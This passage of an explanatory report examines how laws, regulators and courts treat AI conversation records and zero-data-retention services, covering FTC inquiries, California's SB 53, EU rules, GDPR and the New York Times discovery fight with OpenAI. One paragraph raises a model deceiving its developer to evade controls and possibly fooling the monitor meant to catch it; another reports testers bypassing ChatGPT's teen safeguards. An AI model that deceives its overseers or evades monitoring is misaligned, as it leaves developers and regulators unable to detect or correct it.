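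Oregon followed with its own lawsuit on 17 November, asking for at least $2.035 billion. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which links to a parent's account, did not alert parents when a young user asked about subjects such as suicide, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Investigators can test this claim without old conversations by setting up two linked accounts, typing a message as the child and checking whether the parent gets an alert.

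The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, ran tests of this kind with simulated children. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that 41% of ChatGPT's responses contained harmful content, that this rose to 82% when testers used simple ways around the safeguards, and that almost no alerts were sent to parents. The group has campaigned on the issue and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's case. Its testers also chose dangerous subjects, so 41% is not the rate for teenagers' ordinary conversations. But if OpenAI promised that alerts would work in a crisis, repeated failures in simulated crises are strong evidence against that promise.

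### What the FTC has asked AI companies

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots, when acting as companions, affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC ordered each company to explain how it measures, tests and monitors harm before and after releasing a chatbot. Companies also had to supply examples of replies on sensitive topics and statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*. They had 45 days to respond.

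A service that stores no conversations could have answered some of these questions. It could have described its tests and, if it had counted sensitive conversations while they were in memory, reported the totals. To give examples of replies, it would have needed artificial conversations or ones that users had agreed to share. It would also have struggled to explain an unexpected rise in the totals.

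In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson still described the resulting report as forthcoming. He told Miller and Swift (2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*) that lawmakers needed empirical evidence because their debates revolved around anecdotes and prominent incidents. The FTC does not appear to have published the report by early December, so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of evidence it found convincing.

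The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to penalties. On 30 September, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reported that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and that the FTC also plans to request information from METR. Anthropic had agreed to give METR access to transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents, so an outside reviewer's files may become evidence even if the reviewer never intended them for a regulator.

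### Frontier-AI laws in three states

Consumer law mostly responds to what companies say about their products. Three states also require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and has stricter rules for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

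SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks either. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Unlike the FTC's rule, it doesn't make an unsupported claim a violation in itself, but a developer with no evidence would find it hard to argue that its statement was reasonable. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

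New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

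### Reporting an incident that nobody saw

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York allows 72 hours for critical safety incidents.

California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never learns of an incident doesn't miss the deadline. Suppose someone uses a model through a business account with ZDR to attack a water company in January. The business finds the attacker's files in April and tells the developer on the 10th. If that counts as discovery, the developer has until 25 April to report to California. Under New York's rule, it would probably have until the 13th. The January conversation is gone by then, and even a copy kept for 30 days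 would have expired, so the developer can report little beyond what the business told it.

This gives a developer some reason not to look for incidents. SB 53 partly counters that by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and by penalising them if they don't follow those frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, and could promise only light monitoring of ZDR traffic. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires a channel for the public to report incidents.

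Some reportable incidents would be obvious without transcripts, such as an attack that killed 60 people, although investigators might not know that a model had helped. SB 53 also covers less obvious incidents, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such an incident counts even if nobody is hurt, so there may be no victim or police report to alert the developer. A live monitor would have to detect the deception as it happened, and the model may be deceiving that same monitor.

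Most failures that would worry a hospital or bank are too small for these laws to cover. If the toddler in case A died of the overdose, the death would not normally count as a critical safety incident under California law. The bank assistant's bias would not count either.

### What an auditor could inspect

An auditor of a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service can inspect much of the system that handled past conversations, even though the conversations themselves can't be read. The history of software versions and settings would show whether a classifier was running, and billing data would show how much traffic passed through it. An auditor with this history could have found that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

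Auditors could also test the live checks by sending dangerous requests through accounts that the developer couldn't recognise. They could read the developer's own test records and its staff's conversations with the model, because customers' ZDR agreements don't cover these. They could examine records in customers' storage if the customers gave permission.

Even then, an auditor couldn't certify that no patient had received a wrong dose. Nor could an auditor certify that no unforeseen failure had occurred in deleted conversations. An honest audit report would limit its conclusions to the tests and software the auditor had examined. How far Illinois's auditors will go is still unknown, because the first audits are more than a year away.

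### The European approach

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

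Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining, with evidence, why it considers the risks acceptable. The FTC usually asks to see a company's evidence only after the company has advertised. The EU code concentrates on dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a company could have an excellent report and still know little about whether its model gives people wrong drug doses.

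The code also requires monitoring after release, but it does not require providers to keep every conversation. Its examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, monitoring of public forums, and privacy-preserving logging. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their models. These methods would help detect faults that many people encounter, but a fault in one bank's private system might never be reported on a public forum.

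The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to someone's health. A single death can qualify, so the toddler's case might be reportable in Europe even though it wouldn't be in California.

The European deadlines also start only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. But under the code, providers should look beyond their own logs, at sources such as police and media reports, and make it easy for other companies and users to report incidents. A ZDR provider could learn about the toddler's death this way if the parent mentions the chatbot to a doctor, but it is unlikely to learn about harm that nobody connects with an AI.

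### Whether regulators will accept other evidence

No US or EU authority appears to have publicly accepted or ruled out attestation, aggregate statistics or synthetic replay as a replacement for conversation records. In the cases so far, companies or users had kept records, or outsiders could test the product, so regulators haven't had to decide.

Attestation seems most likely to work for claims about software. If Zoom had published attestations showing that its servers never received the encryption keys, those attestations would have been directly relevant to the FTC's complaint.

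One possible way to substantiate statistics is an independent audit, which Texas was willing to allow for the company's figures in the Pieces settlement. A ZDR provider could ask an auditor to check how its software counted failures in memory before deleting the text. But the auditor would still need some readable conversations to measure how many failures the software missed.

Replay may come before a court first, because critics of ChatGPT already use simulated users. Oregon needs only a few clear failures to refute a promise that the alerts always work. OpenAI could answer with its own simulations, but to support that promise it would need a great many successful alerts and would have to show that its simulated teenagers resemble real ones.

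## Legal duties to keep records and to delete them

Companies can't always choose how long to keep AI conversations. Some laws require them to keep records, privacy law requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, and a lawsuit can halt deletion.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Under *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

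A hospital chatbot that recommends doses may count as a medical device, in which case the later date would probably apply. A bank's assistant is high-risk if it helps decide who gets a loan, but probably not if it only gives general advice.

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

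The article doesn't mention conversation text, so a log of times, model versions and classifier results might be enough for some systems. But if a triage chatbot told a patient with chest pain to wait until morning, such a log wouldn't show whether the chatbot had misunderstood the symptoms. A company that left out the text would have to explain how such risks could still be identified from its log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that even recording every input and output isn't enough, because many failures come from confusion over what the person and the AI were each supposed to do. Regulators don't have to accept that reading, which would require much more logging than most companies do.

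The EU AI Act's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep these logs for "at least six months", unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring assistant on a hosted model can keep the log itself while the model's developer keeps nothing.

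Six months is much longer than the 30 days at issue in the 2026 retention dispute. It would have been long enough for Anthropic to find its April break-in, but perhaps not the January one.

### Longer periods in finance and health

Some older laws require firms to keep records for years. They don't mention chatbots, but they can apply to what a chatbot writes.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
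|---|---|---|---|
| EU's MiFID II | Investment firms | Electronic communications about client orders | 5 years |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers | Communications relating to their business | 3 years |
| New York's rules for health professionals | Doctors | Patient records | 6 years |

If an investment firm's chatbot takes an order from a client, the firm probably has to keep the conversation. An employer probably doesn't have to keep a conversation in which an employee asks a model to tidy a spreadsheet. A doctor has to document a patient's treatment, but it might be enough to note that a chatbot suggested a certain dose, which wouldn't preserve the chatbot's actual words.

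These duties fall on the bank or doctor, so they don't prevent an AI provider from offering zero data retention (ZDR). But a regulated firm may need its own copy of a conversation that the provider deletes.

### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any conversation that contains information about an identifiable person. Article 5 requires this data to be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose (data minimisation) and kept in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" (storage limitation). Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it.

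The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a company has to justify how long it keeps data by its purpose for keeping it. Keeping chats for thirty days to detect attacks spread over several sessions is fairly easy to defend. It would be much harder to defend keeping everyone's chats for years in case someone later thinks of a new question, because the GDPR requires a company to specify its purpose when it collects the data. This requirement is a serious obstacle to keeping transcripts for case C, the failure nobody had thought to look for.

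In its 2024 report on ChatGPT, the European Data Protection Board told OpenAI to inform users clearly that their conversations might be used for training, but it set no retention period for logs. Under the board's 2023 guidelines on the right of access, which lets people request a copy of their data, a company with a very short retention period needs a way to avoid erasing the data while it handles a request. A user who received dangerous advice from a chatbot could use this right to get the conversation, but only if the provider had stored it.

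Despite the right to erasure, a company may keep data if EU or member-state law requires it, which would cover the AI Act's logs, or if the data is necessary for legal claims. An American court's order is not EU or member-state law, so the company would have to rely on the legal-claims exception.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

In a footnote to its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI bases its ZDR exception for flagged images on a legal duty to report child sexual abuse material. The US statute, section 2258A of the federal criminal code, requires online providers to report apparent instances of such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they actually know about them. Providers must then preserve the reported content for a year. The statute explicitly does not require them to search for such material, but a provider that scans images is more likely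 to learn of material it must report. Keeping a flagged image until someone has looked at it is partly OpenAI's own choice about how to comply.

The exception in OpenAI's footnote is also narrower than the law, because it mentions only images. Since 2024, providers have also had to report apparent attempts to entice a child into sexual activity, which can happen entirely in text.

The exception and the statute are of little help in judging an AI's ordinary behaviour. The retained images show what some users sent or generated, but they can't be used to check whether the AI recommended wrong doses or gave biased advice.

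### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025, they asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep all of them, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

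Wang was not satisfied with OpenAI's answers. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on 13 May, she told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang refused to reconsider the order three days later.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the services affected.

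| Service | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without a ZDR agreement | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with ZDR | No |

Enterprise and ZDR customers were unaffected by the order for different reasons. OpenAI stores Enterprise conversations for as long as the customer chooses, but Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her order excluded them. OpenAI had no ZDR logs to preserve, and explained, "Because it is not stored, this court order doesn't affect that data."

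OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein in June 2025, calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented". Stein upheld it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

If that is right, the copying rate in the surviving logs would be lower than the true rate. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain copied articles, and users delete half of those but only 5% of the rest. The rate among the surviving conversations would be about 0.05%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

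The two sides later agreed to end the duty, and the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had identified, wherever the requests came from.

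In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. Such controls would have made Wang's order easier to comply with. In a ZDR service, though, they would start saving customers' text, so customers would want to know who could use them.

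### Handing over 20 million conversations

The next dispute was over who could read the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The news organisations later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search that sample and hand over only the relevant conversations.

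Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. She noted that another judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers its entire sample of five million records. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

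Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations that don't contain the news organisations' articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Search results would show some copied articles, but to estimate how common copying was, the plaintiffs also needed the conversations without any. If reviewers found no copying in a random sample of 20 million conversations, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 6.7 million.

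In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that the sample was no longer random by the time they got it. They allege that OpenAI let more than a million of the selected conversations be deleted and replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs say these replacements make up 10% of the sample.

That might barely change an estimate of something common, but it could hide something rare. If 2,000 of the original 20 million conversations contained copied articles, losing 10% of all the conversations at random would remove about 200 of those 2,000. If the losses were concentrated in the kind of conversation that tends to contain copying, most of the 2,000 could be gone. The plaintiffs say the sample under-represents conversations in which ChatGPT fetched news articles from the web, the kind they most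 wanted to study.

OpenAI also made more than 19 billion redactions to the first version. Wang called that version "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted one in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described the conversations as recently discovered.

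In the motion for sanctions, filed on 9 July, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of logs and hiding its ability to search them. They want the court to treat it as established that the logs showed "substantial and systematic" copying. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

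The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that the parties were also still waiting for a decision on whether the judge could settle the copyright claims without a trial.

### Deleting before and after a dispute begins

As the News Plaintiffs point out, the US federal appeals court in New York held in *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001) that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to litigation. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003) added that a company must suspend its routine deletion once it can see a lawsuit coming.

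Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if a company should have preserved electronic information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the missing information was unfavourable to the company only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York confirmed that negligence is not enough for such an instruction.

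A provider that has always deleted conversations immediately therefore has a good defence. If a parent complains in June about advice given in March, the provider had no duty in March to save that conversation, because nobody expected a lawsuit then and the general possibility of one doesn't create the duty.

After the complaint arrives, the provider and the business that runs the chatbot must both keep whatever records they still have. The provider's may include software versions, settings, classifier results and billing records, and the business may have its own copy of the conversation. A company that turned on ZDR the week after receiving the parent's letter would look far worse than one that had offered it for years.

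A company can also fail in its duty to preserve evidence by leaving an existing deletion setting unchanged. During the antitrust litigation over its app store, Google kept a setting that deleted employees' internal chats after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. In 2023, a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve evidence, and he later let jurors infer that the lost chats would have hurt its case.

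It is less clear whether a court could make a ZDR provider start recording. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site didn't log visitors' requests, but they stayed in its server's memory for about six hours. A federal magistrate judge in California ruled that the requests in memory counted as stored information and ordered the site to start saving them, with visitors' internet addresses masked. A district judge upheld the order.

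The magistrate judge did not punish TorrentSpy for having kept no logs before then. But the studios won by default later that year because the site's operators had deliberately destroyed other evidence, including forum posts.

By the same reasoning, a court could order a provider to save ZDR conversations from then on, since the text is in memory while the model answers. Another court might rule differently, because a trial court's 2007 decision doesn't bind it and a list of film downloads is much less sensitive than a hospital's conversations with patients. Still, ZDR protects past conversations more reliably than future ones. The new monitoring systems from OpenAI and Anthropic also leave text in the customer's storage for a time, and a court could order that text preserved.

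### Suing without a log

In an American civil case, the person suing usually has to prove that her account is more likely true than not. The parent in case A, whose toddler got ten times the safe dose, would have to show what the chatbot wrote, that the company was legally at fault, and that following the advice caused the harm. A missing log doesn't shift this burden to the company.

The parent can still testify about what she read, and a jury may believe her. A screenshot, the pharmacist's notes, or a message repeating the advice to her partner would support her account. If an expert re-ran her question 100 times and got the wrong dose only once, that would not mean her account had only a 1% chance of being true, because people who got correct answers have no reason to sue, and wrong answers will therefore be much more common among complaints than among conversations.

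The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these cases easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court must presume the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut that presumption.

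The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that never had the conversation can't be penalised under that duty for failing to produce it. But the court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, a company that makes high-risk medical AI without proper logs could therefore have to prove that the product was safe. The maker of a chatbot outside the high-risk category would have no such logging duty to break.

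A court can also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts will have to decide whether a missing conversation record contributes to that difficulty or is just a gap in the claimant's evidence.

The company might also argue that bad advice isn't a defective product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader injured herself, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. That case arose under the old directive. The new one covers software, which a chatbot uses to generate its advice, but its preamble says that information is not a product, so companies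 will probably cite the case.

For the biased bank assistant in case B, European discrimination law may be more useful. Under the Racial Equality Directive, if a customer establishes facts that suggest ethnic discrimination in a service, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. The Court of Justice went further in *Danfoss* (1989), a sex discrimination case about a pay system that nobody could understand. Once a worker showed that women earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that its system was fair.

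A bank that deleted every conversation might find such proof difficult. But the Danfoss worker had pay figures for a large group of employees, while a bank's customer sees only the advice she receives. She would probably need a consumer group or regulator to send the assistant matched questions under different names before she had enough evidence to shift the burden of proof to the bank.
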